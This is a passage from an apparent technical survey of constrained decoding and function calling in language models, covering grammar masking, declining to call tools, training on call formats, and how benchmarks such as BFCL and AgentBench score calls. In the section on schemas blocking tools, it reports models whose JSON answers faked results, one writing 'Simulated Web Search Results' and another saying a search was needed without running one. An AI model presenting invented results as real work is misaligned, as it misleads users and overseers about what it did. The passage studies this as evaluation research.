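The two distributions agree only if the product of the $Z_t$ is the same for every valid output. In the example, the product is 0.01 for `search_hotels` and 1 for `find_flights`, so masking makes `search_hotels` 100 times as likely and leaves the probability of `find_flights` unchanged.

To sample from $P(x \mid L)$ token by token, the engine would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would then complete a valid output. That chance is 0.01 after `search` and 1 after `find`. Calculating it exactly means considering every possible continuation, which is impractical for a long call. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) credits *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park et al., 2024) with naming the problem and offering the first correction. Loula and colleagues later extended the correction to sequential Monte Carlo,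 which develops many partial outputs in parallel and reweights them as it goes.

The harness can also get the last column exactly by letting the model write freely at a temperature of 1 and using the silent retry described earlier. Here it would take about nine attempts on average, because only 10.9% of the outputs are valid. When the model usually writes valid calls, retrying takes little extra compute, but masking distorts little then anyway.

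### Leaving room to decline

The right action is often to call no tool. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to calling no tool, 0.06 to tool A and 0.04 to tool B, but the grammar allows only the two tools. Masking removes the 0.90 and rescales the rest, so the model calls A with probability 0.06/0.10 = 60% and B with probability 40%. If the engine always takes the most likely token, it calls A every time. The log would show a valid call but not the 0.90 probability of calling no tool.

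Grammar-aligned decoding can't prevent this. The model makes only one choice, so masking and conditioning on validity give the same 60%. The problem is that the set of valid outputs lacks an explicit "no tool" option. Adding one restores the original probabilities if the model's whole 0.90 goes to it.

In practice, the 0.90 probability of declining may be spread over many wordings. For example, the model might begin with "None" with probability 0.20 and with "I", as in "I don't have a tool for that", with probability 0.70. If the grammar accepts only "None", the mask removes the 0.70. The model then declines with probability 0.20/0.30 = 0.67, and the two tools share 0.33 instead of the original 0.10.

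Lee tested how well the fix works. The test used 200 pairs of items from MetaTool, a benchmark of whether to use a tool and which one. Both items in a pair have the same user request and offer ten tools, but only one of the two lists includes a suitable tool. The prompt told the model to answer "None" if nothing fitted. Lee ran three small Qwen3 models in English and Korean under three conditions, with the same prompt each time:

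- free: the model could write up to 256 tokens;
- one line: generation stopped at the end of the first line;
- grammar: the model had one line and could write only one of the ten tool names or "None".

The middle condition is there because a grammar does two things at once. It limits what the model can write, and it also ends the answer early. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and language | Declining: free | One line | Grammar | Choosing the tool: free | One line | Grammar |
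|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 16.5 | 43.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 38.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 34.0 | 45.0 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 30.5 | 41.0 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 72.5 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 55.2 | 68.7 |

Even with "None" in the grammar, the models declined correctly 8.8 to 29.5 points less often than in free generation in four of the six rows. In the other two rows, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The models chose the right tool more often in every row. Averaging over both kinds of item would show a 7.7-point gain and hide the loss.

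In two rows, the middle condition separates the effect of stopping after one line from the effect of the grammar. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered the score for declining by 20.0 points and the grammar raised it by 19.5, so comparing only the first and last conditions would show almost no change. For the largest model in English, tool choice rose by 59.6 points in total, but 53.7 of those came from stopping after one line. Long answers probably mentioned several tools, which Lee's scoring counts as wrong. Comparing only free and constrained output would have wrongly credited the grammar with those 53.7 points.

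Lee argues that the grammar makes answers readable but doesn't improve the decisions. Of 698 cases in which the grammar turned a failure to decline into a correct refusal, 545 had no readable answer beforehand, and none was a correct refusal that the scoring rule had misread. In the other 153, a readable wrong answer apparently became right, so making answers readable accounts for most of the effect but perhaps not all of it.

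The size of the loss may not carry over to deployed systems. Lee sent the models raw text to continue, without the chat template they were trained on. With the template, far fewer outputs were unreadable (1.8% instead of 48.5% for the smallest model in English), so a grammar would have less to repair. But the models then tended to begin by repeating the label `tool:`, which no allowed answer starts with, so the mask removed almost all of the first token's probability. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model in English, the median share removed was 33% on raw text and 100% with the template. In an exploratory analysis on raw text, the harm from the grammar changed little until that share reached about 48%, then rose steeply. A tester whose server reports token probabilities can log this share and should look closely at any item where it is large.

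### More valid calls, but how many more correct ones?

The most striking gain for tool calls comes from a study whose main subject is something else. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, noticed that small models often invent a plausible tool name instead of copying the one in the schema. (The first author is a different Lee.) Their method, PA-Tool, changes the names to suit the model. It shows the model a tool's description, samples 32 possible names, and scores each candidate $s_i$ by the number of others that are nearly the same:

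$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{I}\left(d(s_i, s_j) \le 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other, $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest candidate, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The candidate with the highest score becomes the tool's name. When the model calls the tool, the harness translates this name back to the original.

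For comparison, Lee and colleagues kept the original names and used constrained decoding to block all others. They measured tool choice on the 105 cases of RoTBench, a benchmark with 568 tools, and correct declining on MetaTool:

| Model | Right tool: original | Renamed | Constrained | Declining: original | Renamed | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4% | 18.1% | 65.7% | 83.6% | 86.2% | 60.9% |
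| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 55.2% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 43.6% | 60.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 68.6% | 64.8% | 53.5% | 66.0% | 66.2% |

Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 49.5% to 78.1%, and the 3-billion-parameter version gained even more. Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to removing format errors. If so, the original scores were a poor measure of whether these models could choose a tool.

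The gain was smaller when the arguments also had to be correct. Qwen2.5-7B identified the right parameters in 20.0% of cases without the constraint and 31.4% with it, a rise of 11.4 points, compared with 28.6 for tool choice. This is partly because the schema listed the permitted tool names but required only that the arguments form a JSON object, so the model could still invent a parameter.

On MetaTool, the constraint lowered the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B correctly declined to call a tool from 83.6% to 60.9%, even though the grammar included "None" as an option. Lee and colleagues suggest that a list of permitted names biases the model towards naming a tool. That could be true of this model but not of all models, since both Llama models correctly declined more often with the constraint. When the tools were also renamed, Qwen2.5-3B's rate fell only to 74.5%, because the mask has less to remove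 when the model would have written the permitted name anyway.

Verma found no benefit for models that already wrote valid calls. The test used two categories of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, one in which a call was due and one in which no tool was relevant, with 40 items from each for each of five random seeds:

| Model | Valid format: free | Constrained | Correct call: free | Constrained |
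|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

Constrained decoding raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls by 15.5 points but its share of correct calls by only 5.5 points. Without the constraint, about 62% of its valid calls were correct. If the newly valid calls had been correct at the same rate, accuracy would have risen by about 9.5 points. The format errors may have occurred on harder items, or the constraint may have pushed the model into worse calls. Either way, a tester can't estimate the effect of perfect formatting by assuming that malformed calls would have been correct as often as valid ones.

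In the same experiment, Verma had to leave out a fourth model because the scorer couldn't read its calls. The scorer counted unreadable calls as decisions not to act, so the model appeared to decline correctly on 97.5% of the items where no tool was relevant, the best result of all.

### Errors that remain in the arguments

Constraining the tool's name can also leave the errors in a different part of the call. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) gave Qwen2.5 models 200 tasks from the same leaderboard, each with two to four candidate functions. The model first reasoned for a fixed number of tokens and then wrote its call. In the constrained version, the harness calculated each candidate name's probability, inserted the most probable one and let the model write the arguments freely.

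| Reasoning tokens | 1.5B: free | 1.5B: constrained name | 7B: free | 7B: constrained name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 47.5% | 40.5% | 58.5% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 62.5% | 82.5% | 63.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 58.0% | 18.0% | 33.5% |

After 256 tokens of reasoning without the constraint, the smaller model chose the wrong function in 28% of tasks and invented one in another 18%. The constraint eliminated both kinds of error, which together had affected 46% of tasks, but the share of correct calls rose by only 33 points. Argument errors rose by the other 13 points.

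The larger model's result after 32 tokens is harder to explain. Its failures rose from 17.5% to 36.5% under the constraint, all of them in the arguments. The model almost never got the name wrong when it wrote freely, so the added failures can't be name errors that turned into argument errors. The constrained procedure must have caused them.

Qi blames the way the harness inserted the name, on the grounds that the model writes worse arguments after a prefix supplied as fixed text than after one it generated itself. This explanation is only partial. A model's predictions depend on the preceding tokens, whoever wrote them, so an inserted prefix can do harm only if it differs from what the model would have written, for example in spacing or tokenization. Comparing the two token sequences would test this. In two of Qi's three printed examples, the model followed the inserted name with the start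 of a new user message instead of any arguments. A grammar covering the whole call would have blocked that, so the result is an argument against constraining only the name.

Qi got better results from a prompt that asked the model to name the function and its main arguments before writing the call. With this prompt and no constrained decoding, the larger model solved 83.0% of the tasks and invented no functions.

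### When the schema for the answer blocks the tools

Many systems use tools and also need the final answer in JSON so that another program can read it. Li and colleagues found that turning on tool use and JSON output together could stop an agent from using its tools at all. The problem first appeared in a production system that researched business customers.

The mask caused this. Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag in angle brackets, but the server had compiled the final answer's schema into a grammar that applied from the first token. A JSON object can't begin with an angle bracket, and the server treats one inside a JSON string as ordinary text, so the model could not start a tool call.

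To rule out other causes, Li and colleagues tested seven models with the tools alone, the schema alone, and both together, on tasks that all required outside information. They also checked the raw output stream for calls that the parser might have lost, and found none in the affected runs. According to Lee's summary of the results, every open-weight model always called a tool when given the tools alone, but never did when the schema was added. Setting the tool choice to "required" did not always help.

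Li and colleagues measure the effect as a suppression rate,

$$SR = 1 - \frac{TIR_{\text{both}}}{TIR_{\text{tools only}}},$$

where $TIR$ is the share of requests with at least one tool call. The rate is 1 if the schema stops every call. An invalid-call rate would miss the problem completely, and the agent's answers fit the schema perfectly.

Some of those answers had blank lists in every field. Others were more misleading. One model filled a field with the words "Simulated Web Search Results", and another reported that a search was needed but did not run one. The mask alone is enough to explain the missing calls, so these outputs needn't mean that the models were lazy or dishonest. Li and colleagues hypothesize that models may give the schema priority over the action, but their experiment can't show what the models would have done without the mask.

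Their remedy is to run the agent in two passes. The model first uses its tools with no schema enforced, and the server applies the schema only when the model writes the final answer. This restored the tool calls and kept the answers valid. A grammar that permits either a tool call or a final answer should also work if the serving engine supports one. Before testing an agent that has both tools and an enforced schema, a tester can send one request that clearly needs a tool and check that the model makes a tool call.

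### Does a forced format make models reason worse?

Tam and colleagues started this dispute with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which found that models did worse on tasks when they had to answer in a set format. A developer can request JSON in the prompt or enforce it in the decoder. *The Format Tax* (2026) separated the effects of the two and attributed most of the decline to the prompt. According to Lee, requesting a format lowered performance by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered performance by a further 1.6.

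Verma came to the opposite conclusion with 200 school mathematics problems and three models:

| Model | No format | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON raised the scores of two models and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered Llama's score by another 25.3 points, Qwen3-8B's by 1.2 and gpt-oss-20b's by 4.4, though the gpt-oss-20b result was noisier. Verma concludes that the loss comes mainly from the decoder. But that conclusion depends heavily on Llama, because the other two models did better with enforced JSON than with no format at all.

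The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. An average loss of 1.6 points is compatible with a large loss for one model and almost none for the others. Readers can infer little from either figure about a model that the study didn't include. *The Format Tax* also warns against applying its results to function calling, where a constraint determines which answers the model can give as well as how it writes them. Lee's results on declining show why that warning matters. Lee also says that the enforcement figure in *The Format Tax* includes the effect of ending the answer early.

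Other faults can easily be mistaken for harm caused by an output format. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B solved only 27.2% of the problems with no format restriction, far below its usual score of about 92%. The model's thinking mode was on, and the token limit cut off most answers before they reached a result. Verma noticed the fault because the score was implausible, but a five-point drop would have been much harder to spot.

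For an agent, the practical question is whether the model can reason before the grammar takes effect. It can't if the schema accepts only a tool name and its arguments. The harness can let the model reason freely first and apply the grammar only to the call, but Qi's results show that this needs testing too. Running the same tasks once with free output, once with the format requested and once with it enforced shows how much the format reduces the model's performance. If enforcing the format also ends the answer early, a fourth run with only the early stop isolates that effect.

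### What a provider's guarantee covers

*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, published when OpenAI introduced strict schemas in August 2024, reported that the new version of GPT-4o scored 100% on following complex schemas, while the GPT-4 of June 2023 scored below 40%. Most of that difference came from the model, since training alone had brought the new GPT-4o to 93% and constrained decoding added the last seven points. The test was OpenAI's own, and it measured whether the output fitted the schema, not whether the content was correct.

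OpenAI still promises reliable schema adherence only in strict mode. Developers have reported malformed calls from Gemini, which suggests that other hosted models may lack a constraint that prevents such calls. With an open-weight model, the guarantee depends on which provider serves the model, as it did with Kimi K2.

Constrained decoding doesn't guarantee that values are correct or that actions are allowed. If the schema describes a date only as text, the model can enter a date that doesn't exist. A token limit can also cut off a call before its closing brace.

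Required fields cause the same problem as a grammar without a "no tool" option. In OpenAI's strict mode, the schema must mark every field as required. If the user hasn't said how many people are travelling, the model can ask, but once it has begun a call it has to write some number, which produces a valid call containing a guess. The tester can prevent this by letting the field also accept `null`, which OpenAI recommends for optional arguments, and by having the harness ask the user when the value is `null`.

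A tester has to turn strict mode off and count again to find out how often the model itself breaks the schema. Someone who only wants to know how the deployed agent will behave should leave strict mode on and record that it was on.

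## Training models to call functions

Constrained decoding blocks faulty tokens without changing the probabilities the model assigns to them. Training lowers those probabilities, so the model rarely generates "two" where a schema requires an integer, even without constraints. Native function calling depends on this training, because a model can use a fixed call format without examples in its prompt only if it has been trained on that format.

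### One training example

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples of good behaviour. For tool use, each example is a whole conversation, including tool declarations, calls and results. The chat template converts the conversation into a string and marks the boundaries with special tokens, which are vocabulary entries with a single purpose, such as opening a tool call. The parser can then look for that token instead of a label like "Action:", which might also appear in an email.

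The flight search could give this training example:

| Part of the string | Content | Carries the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The `search_flights` schema | No |
| Request | Flights for two people from Lisbon to Oslo on 12 November 2026 | No |
| Start of the reply | The marker that opens the assistant's turn | No |
| Start of the call | The marker that opens a tool call | Yes |
| Call | `{"name": "search_flights", "arguments": {"origin": "LIS", "destination": "OSL", "date": "2026-11-12", "passengers": 2}}` | Yes |
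| End of the call | The markers that close the call and the turn | Yes |
| Tool result | A list of flights | No |
| Answer | A sentence about the flights, and the marker that closes the turn | Yes |

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. Let $x_t$ be the token at position $t$, and let $w_t$ be 1 for tokens that the model will have to write itself and 0 for the rest. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_t w_t \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t w_t},$$

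where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the token, given everything before it. A developer who cares only about calls can set $w_t$ to 0 for the final answer too. Tool results have to stay out of the loss, because a model that learned to predict them would also learn to make them up.

In the earlier masking example, the model gave the token `2` a probability of 0.36 after `"passengers": `. Its loss at that position is $-\ln 0.36 \approx 1.02$. If training raises the probability to 0.99, the loss falls to about 0.01, and a mask would remove at most 0.01 of the probability.

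Training gives every token in a call the same weight, and most of those tokens are part of its format. The braces, quotation marks and argument names recur across examples, but the model has to work out values such as dates from each new request. Training will therefore probably teach the format well before it makes the values reliable.

### Checking the training data

Developers usually have a language model write the tens of thousands of training examples they need, and must then discard the bad ones. *APIGen* (2024), a pipeline from Salesforce, checks the format of each call, executes it, and then asks a language model whether the result fits the request. *ToolACE* (2024) uses mostly invented tools, so it can't execute the calls and relies on rules and a model judge instead.

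Both filters leave calls in a usable form, but models trained on the two datasets fail differently. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on each. On 200 tasks that needed calls to several functions, the ToolACE model made the wrong number of calls 36% of the time and the APIGen model 5.5%. The ToolACE model made the right number of calls but got a name or value wrong in another 7% of tasks, and the APIGen model did so in 10%. When the number of calls was right, each model therefore failed about 11% of the time. A check on individual calls can't detect a missing call, which may be how the ToolACE fault got through the filter. The average over all task types hides this fault because most types need only one call.

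The same comparison includes 240 requests for which no available tool was suitable. The APIGen model called a tool anyway 6 times, the ToolACE model 11 times, and a model trained on the study's own dataset 17 times. The last model, for example, called `lawsuit_search` when asked about traffic laws in Texas.

### Learning from rejected calls

Supervised examples show the model good calls but not what happens after a bad one. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own calls in an environment that runs or rejects them, and a program scores the result.

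Suppose the model tries the flight search eight times. Three attempts are correct, three have the wrong date and two are malformed. If a correct search gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, the average reward is 0.375. A common method, in its simplest form, subtracts this average from each reward, so the correct attempts get +0.625 and the other five get −0.375. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the other five less likely, with the same penalty for a malformed call as for a wrong date.

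A developer can give partial credit for a correctly formatted call. If a valid search with the wrong date gets a reward of 0.2, the average rises to 0.45, which puts malformed attempts 0.45 below the average and wrong dates only 0.25 below it. This teaches the format faster, but it also rewards useless valid calls. If all eight attempts are malformed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, which is one reason to do supervised training first.

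*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) describes a variant in which the model writes a note on its failed attempt and earns a reward if the next attempt succeeds. The study classified first-attempt errors, before and after training, as errors in tool choice, parameters or format. The two smallest models, with 1.5 and about 4 billion parameters, often chose the wrong tool before training. Their parameter values improved little or not at all, as one would expect if values are the hard part of a tool call.

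### Errors before and after training

*AgentTuning* (2023) provided early evidence that training reduces invalid actions. It fine-tuned Llama 2 on successful agent runs mixed with general conversations. The original model often repeated itself or took invalid actions, and the tuned versions did so much less. The paper suggests that Llama 2 already had much of the ability and that training brought it out. But the error analysis used the same kinds of task as the training data, so it can't show whether the improvement would carry over to an unfamiliar harness.

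*Agent-FLAN* (2024) objected that agent data of this sort teaches a particular output format and reasoning about the task at the same time. Its developers rewrote much of the data as ordinary conversation, so that the format took up less of the training, and added examples that discouraged invented tool calls. The objection implies that a higher score after tuning could come from better formatting or better reasoning.

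Comparisons between different models support the AgentTuning result but are weaker evidence. Kokane and colleagues found that models tuned for API calls generally invented fewer function and argument names than chat models such as Vicuna. CodeLlama-13B also outperformed many general-purpose models, so training on code may teach some of the same skills.

Further training can also make a model worse at calling functions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) fine-tuned a small model that already handled calls well. On single-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, the first tuned version corrected 157 of the original model's errors but introduced 272 new ones. Accuracy on JavaScript calls fell from 66% to 52% because the training data used only JSON and never showed JavaScript's argument types. Another version had learned to decline when a tool was absent,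 but the leaderboard always offers a tool with a plausible name. On the leaderboard's user-contributed prompts, this version correctly declined in 66.4% of cases, compared with 74.4% for the original. Only one version beat the original on average, and the researchers had designed it after analysing the leaderboard errors.

Some of the errors that remain after training are harmless. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026) reviews the failures of a phone assistant with 270 million parameters. The model often left out an optional setting such as `dial_call: false`. The phone would have done the same thing without it, but the scorer required the arguments to match exactly, so it counted an error.

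### How the Berkeley leaderboard checks a call

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe the most widely used test of this training. The scorer parses each call into an abstract syntax tree, which holds the function name and arguments, and compares the tree with a reference, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter. This method doesn't require running the calls, so it doesn't depend on live services. In 2024 the leaderboard still included real web APIs, and *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) reports that outages and call limits made that part of the evaluation brittle.

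*Live API-Bench* (2025) reuses the leaderboard's error-analysis script and lists its categories in order of precedence: unparseable output, wrong number of calls, faulty call structure, invented function name, wrong function, missing or unexpected arguments, and wrong values. Each failure gets only the first label that applies, so an answer with one call too few and an invented function name counts only as a wrong-number-of-calls error.

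*Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) shows how much can hide behind that label. It tested a 3-billion-parameter model on 30 tasks of each type:

| Task type | Correct behaviour | Tasks passed | Wrong number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One call to the only function | 19 | 11 |
| Multiple | One call to the right function out of several | 13 | 17 |
| Parallel | Several calls to one function | 1 | 29 |
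| Parallel multiple | Several calls to different functions | 9 | 21 |
| Irrelevance | No call | 30 | 0 |

Whenever the model made the right number of calls, it also got the names and arguments right, so every failure involved a wrong number of calls. In the parallel tasks, it nearly always made one call when two were needed. The simple tasks needed exactly one call, so in the 11 it failed, it must have made either none or more than one. If it usually made none, that would also help explain its perfect score on irrelevance. The test used a port of the model to Apple computers, and that port had already needed several repairs, so the software may have lost some calls. The raw outputs would show how many calls the model made and whether the software lost any.

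The leaderboard can test a model through native function calling or as a prompted model. Version 4 added web search, memory tasks and a test of format sensitivity, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*. The format test varies how the prompt presents the functions and the notation it specifies, then measures how much accuracy changes. It doesn't count towards the overall score. Single-turn calls now make up only 30% of that score, so a model's overall rank is a poor guide to its invalid-call rate.

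*Notation Matters* (2026) adapted prompted mode so that models could write calls in several notations. The scorer for multi-turn tasks accepts only Python-style calls, so on those tasks the study could change only the notation of the input.

There is little room left for improvement on simple calls. In October 2026, the untuned model in *Small agents should know what their tools do* scored 95.5% on simple Python tasks, 94.5% on choosing one function from several and 90.0% on making several calls to different functions, but only 64% on Java. The leaderboard's best overall score from June 2024 cannot be compared with a version 4 score because the tasks and their weights have changed.

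Models trained to call functions still often fail at tasks that require many dependent calls. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, generated functions with random names such as `func_yep`, so no model could have seen them in training. Each function needed values that other functions returned. If it received a wrong value, it returned a wrong number and no error message. GPT-5 solved 72.5% of tasks with five necessary functions, 38.2% with ten and 15.0% with twenty. Most of the models wrote syntactically correct calls but passed on wrong or outdated values, which a parser cannot correct. Restating the earlier values at each step raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3% in one comparison.

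### Native calls can score lower than plain text

Training models on a call format has not solved the problem, since they often do worse in that format than in another. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested models in both of the leaderboard's modes, native and prompted, wherever a model supported them. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B did consistently better in prompted mode. GPT-5 nano did better in prompted mode on simple tasks but much better with native calls on multi-turn tasks. The study reported each model's better result, so its scores mix the two modes.

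*MCPVerse* (2025), a benchmark of real-world tools, found a large difference in the other direction:

| Model | Few tools: native | Few tools: prompted | Many tools: native | Many tools: prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.28 | 35.55 | 62.36 | 15.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 46.80 | 45.79 | 32.23 | 24.92 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 44.82 | 49.66 | 53.18 | 37.99 |

The study attributes Claude's sharp drop to a mismatch between the prompt's format and the format it was trained on. That explanation is plausible for the 27-point loss with few tools. With many tools, all three models did worse, so prompt length probably mattered too.

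Albayaydh and colleagues credit Patil and colleagues with the error counts compared earlier, an average of about 77.5 in native mode and 21 in prompted mode, but don't say how many models or tasks the averages cover. They call the leaderboard category "multiple-function-call", which could mean tasks that need one call to the right function or tasks that need several calls. If the category has 200 tasks, as the parallel-multiple category does, the error rates would be about 39% and 10.5%. The comparison is second-hand and remains weak evidence until someone reports it with a denominator.

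A gap of this kind could still be real, with several possible causes. A user asked in *Why Does Function Calling Lower Model Accuracy on Berkeley Leaderboard?* why the November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 85.65% in prompted mode but 79.65% in native mode. The reply pointed out that some native interfaces might not support several calls in one turn, whereas a prompt can ask for them, in which case the number of calls reflects the interface. BoundaryML found that OpenAI's strict mode tended to make too few calls on leaderboard tasks and sometimes answered in plain text, but it gives only a handful of examples and has an interest in the result because it sells a rival prompting tool.

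GPT-5 nano's results suggest another cause. The model apparently solved simple math tasks without calling a tool, which the leaderboard counts as a failure even when the answer is correct. A native interface normally lets the model answer directly, while the prompted mode instructs it to return function calls. Some of the "wrong counts" may therefore be cases where the model reasonably answered without a calculator.

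### Three explanations for fewer invalid calls

The best models of 2025 and 2026 rarely get a function name or argument type wrong in their native call format, although WorldBench still found malformed actions when models had to write JSON as text. The obvious explanation is training on call formats. Models may also have become better at following instructions in general, including those about format. Or the faults may still occur on the provider's server, where a parser, a repair step or a constraint hides them from the tester.

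These explanations predict different results:

| Comparison | Format training | Better instruction following | Provider-side handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's raw text in its native format and in an equally simple new one | Far fewer errors in the native format | Few errors in either | Many errors in either |
| Two copies of a model, one trained on tool calls and one on other instructions | Only the copy trained on tool calls improves | Both improve | Neither improves in raw text |
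| The model's raw text and the server's structured reply | The same faults in both | The same faults in both | Faults in the raw text that are missing from the reply |

Claude Sonnet 4's drop in success rate in *MCPVerse* is consistent with training on a call format. DeepSeek and Qwen had steadier success rates with few tools, which is consistent with general instruction following. A count of invalid calls would be better evidence than success rates.

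Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, come closer to separating form from content. They gave Qwen3 models 300 leaderboard tasks and a scorer that accepted a function name only under the key `name`. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 42.0% without a prompt specifying the keys and 62.3% with one. When they rescored the same outputs and also accepted keys such as `function`, the prompt lowered accuracy by 9.0 points.

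More tolerant scoring can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so under it the model must have scored at least 62.3% with the prompt and at least 71.3% without it. At least 29 points of correct calls had therefore been marked wrong because of their key names. Whatever its training, the model didn't reliably use this scorer's keys until a single instruction named them. This supports the second explanation, but the instruction also made some of the calls themselves worse.

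Direct evidence also supports the third explanation. Kimi K2 had perfect schema accuracy on Moonshot's own service, where the Enforcer blocks undeclared tools, and about 72% on several other deployments. These all ran the same model, so the difference can't be due to training. Other scores also depend on the server. Verma cites a 2026 survey in which one model's accuracy on school mathematics varied by 16.6 points across five serving engines, with the weights and prompts unchanged.

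The server can even fail before the model writes anything. In *DRVEXO-4B-Unified* (2026), four of 3,641 leaderboard requests contained an empty list of tools, which the installed software rejected when tool selection was automatic. The correct response to such a request may well be to make no call, so a harness that treats the rejection as an empty reply could wrongly count it as a success.

One result from Maekawa and colleagues is worth examining for the same reason. In failed runs on tasks that needed twenty functions, Gemini 2.5 Flash made only 1.3 calls on average, compared with 24.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The harness ended a run as soon as the model made no further call. Flash may have stopped early, but developers have reported that Gemini's interface sometimes returns a malformed call as an empty reply with no error, which this harness would have treated as the end of the run. The finish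 reasons would show which happened.

With an open-weight model, a tester can make all three comparisons, although training two copies is expensive. With a closed model, the tester can usually compare only formats, and even that comparison can be misleading if the provider silently repairs calls. The provider could resolve this by publishing the share of attempted calls that its server rejected, repaired or constrained for each model.

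## Testing whether a capability score measured format compliance

Providers don't publish how many calls their servers reject or repair, so readers of a low agent score have to work out whether the model couldn't do the task or couldn't write a valid call. Evaluators disagree about whether that difference matters. In AgentBench, Liu and colleagues attributed invalid formats and actions mostly to poor instruction following, which makes them a real limit of the model. The 2024 guidelines from METR, an evaluation organisation, instead list "failure to follow simple formatting correctly" among spurious failures, which an evaluator should correct before reporting a score.

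The guidelines are about elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, better tools and some extra training. They sort failures into three classes:

| Class | Meaning | Examples | What the evaluator does at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix and unrelated to the underlying ability, with a fix that works on nearly all tasks | The model gets a simple format wrong, or a bug cuts off the instructions | Fixes the fault and reruns the task, patches it and continues, or counts the run as a success |
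| Real | No obvious fix | The model misunderstands a technical concept or struggles to use earlier information | Leaves the failure in the score, after trying to fix it on practice tasks |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix for these tasks might cause trouble on others | The model uses one tool too often | Treats it as spurious, or fixes it on practice tasks and leaves what remains |

METR counts a failure that comes from a model's habits as spurious if an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to identify it, and it keeps recurring in the same direction. A flight search without its "Action Input" line fits that description. Calling a tool before having the necessary inputs, as GPT-4o often did in CostBench, is closer to a real failure, because the agent has lost track of what it has already done. METR had not tested whether failures fall neatly into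 these classes and called its recommendations informed guesses.

AgentBench's reading suits someone who wants to know how well a model will do in a particular harness if nobody changes either of them. METR wants to know what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, because someone might fine-tune a stolen model, and the users of a popular one will try many prompts. Counting a garbled run as a success suits that purpose because it gives a ceiling on the model's ability. It would be unfair in a comparison of two models, because the run might have failed even without the formatting error.

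For either purpose, it helps to know how many points the format cost. The tests below start with the cheapest.

### Bounding the effect from published figures

A table of how the runs ended is enough to roughly bound the score without format failures. Let $S$ be the published score and $F$ the share of runs that ended in a format failure and got no credit. If the harness had accepted those outputs, the score would have been between $S$ and $S+F$. For AgentBench's database tasks, the range is 13.0% to 66.3%, which is too wide to be much use. In the operating-system tasks, only 0.9% of runs ended in an invalid call, so accepting those calls could have added at most 0.9 points.

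A narrower estimate needs an assumption about the lost runs. If a share $q$ of them would have succeeded, the score becomes

$$S' = S + Fq.$$

In the database tasks, 37.9% of runs completed and 13.0% succeeded, so about 34% of completed runs succeeded. If the 53.3% that ended in Invalid Format had succeeded at the same rate, the average would have been about 31%. That estimate is slightly high, because a run without the format error could still have reached the turn limit. Among all runs that did not end in a format failure, 28% succeeded, and using that rate for $q$ gives an average of 28%.

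Both estimates more than double the published score, but they assume the lost runs resembled the others. Suppose two models each attempt 100 database tasks. The stronger one formats 80 answers correctly and solves 40 tasks, while the weaker one formats 20 correctly and solves two. Together they solve 42 tasks from 100 correctly formatted answers, a pooled estimate of 42%. Estimating each model separately gives 50% and 10%, an average of 30%. The pooled estimate is 12 points higher because most of the lost runs belong to the weaker model.

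AgentBench probably has some of this bias. Its eight commercial models averaged 23.6% on the database tasks, compared with 8.6% for its 19 open models, which also had more format failures over the whole benchmark. Estimating each model separately would remove the bias from these differences between models, but Liu and colleagues published each model's outcomes only for all eight environments together.

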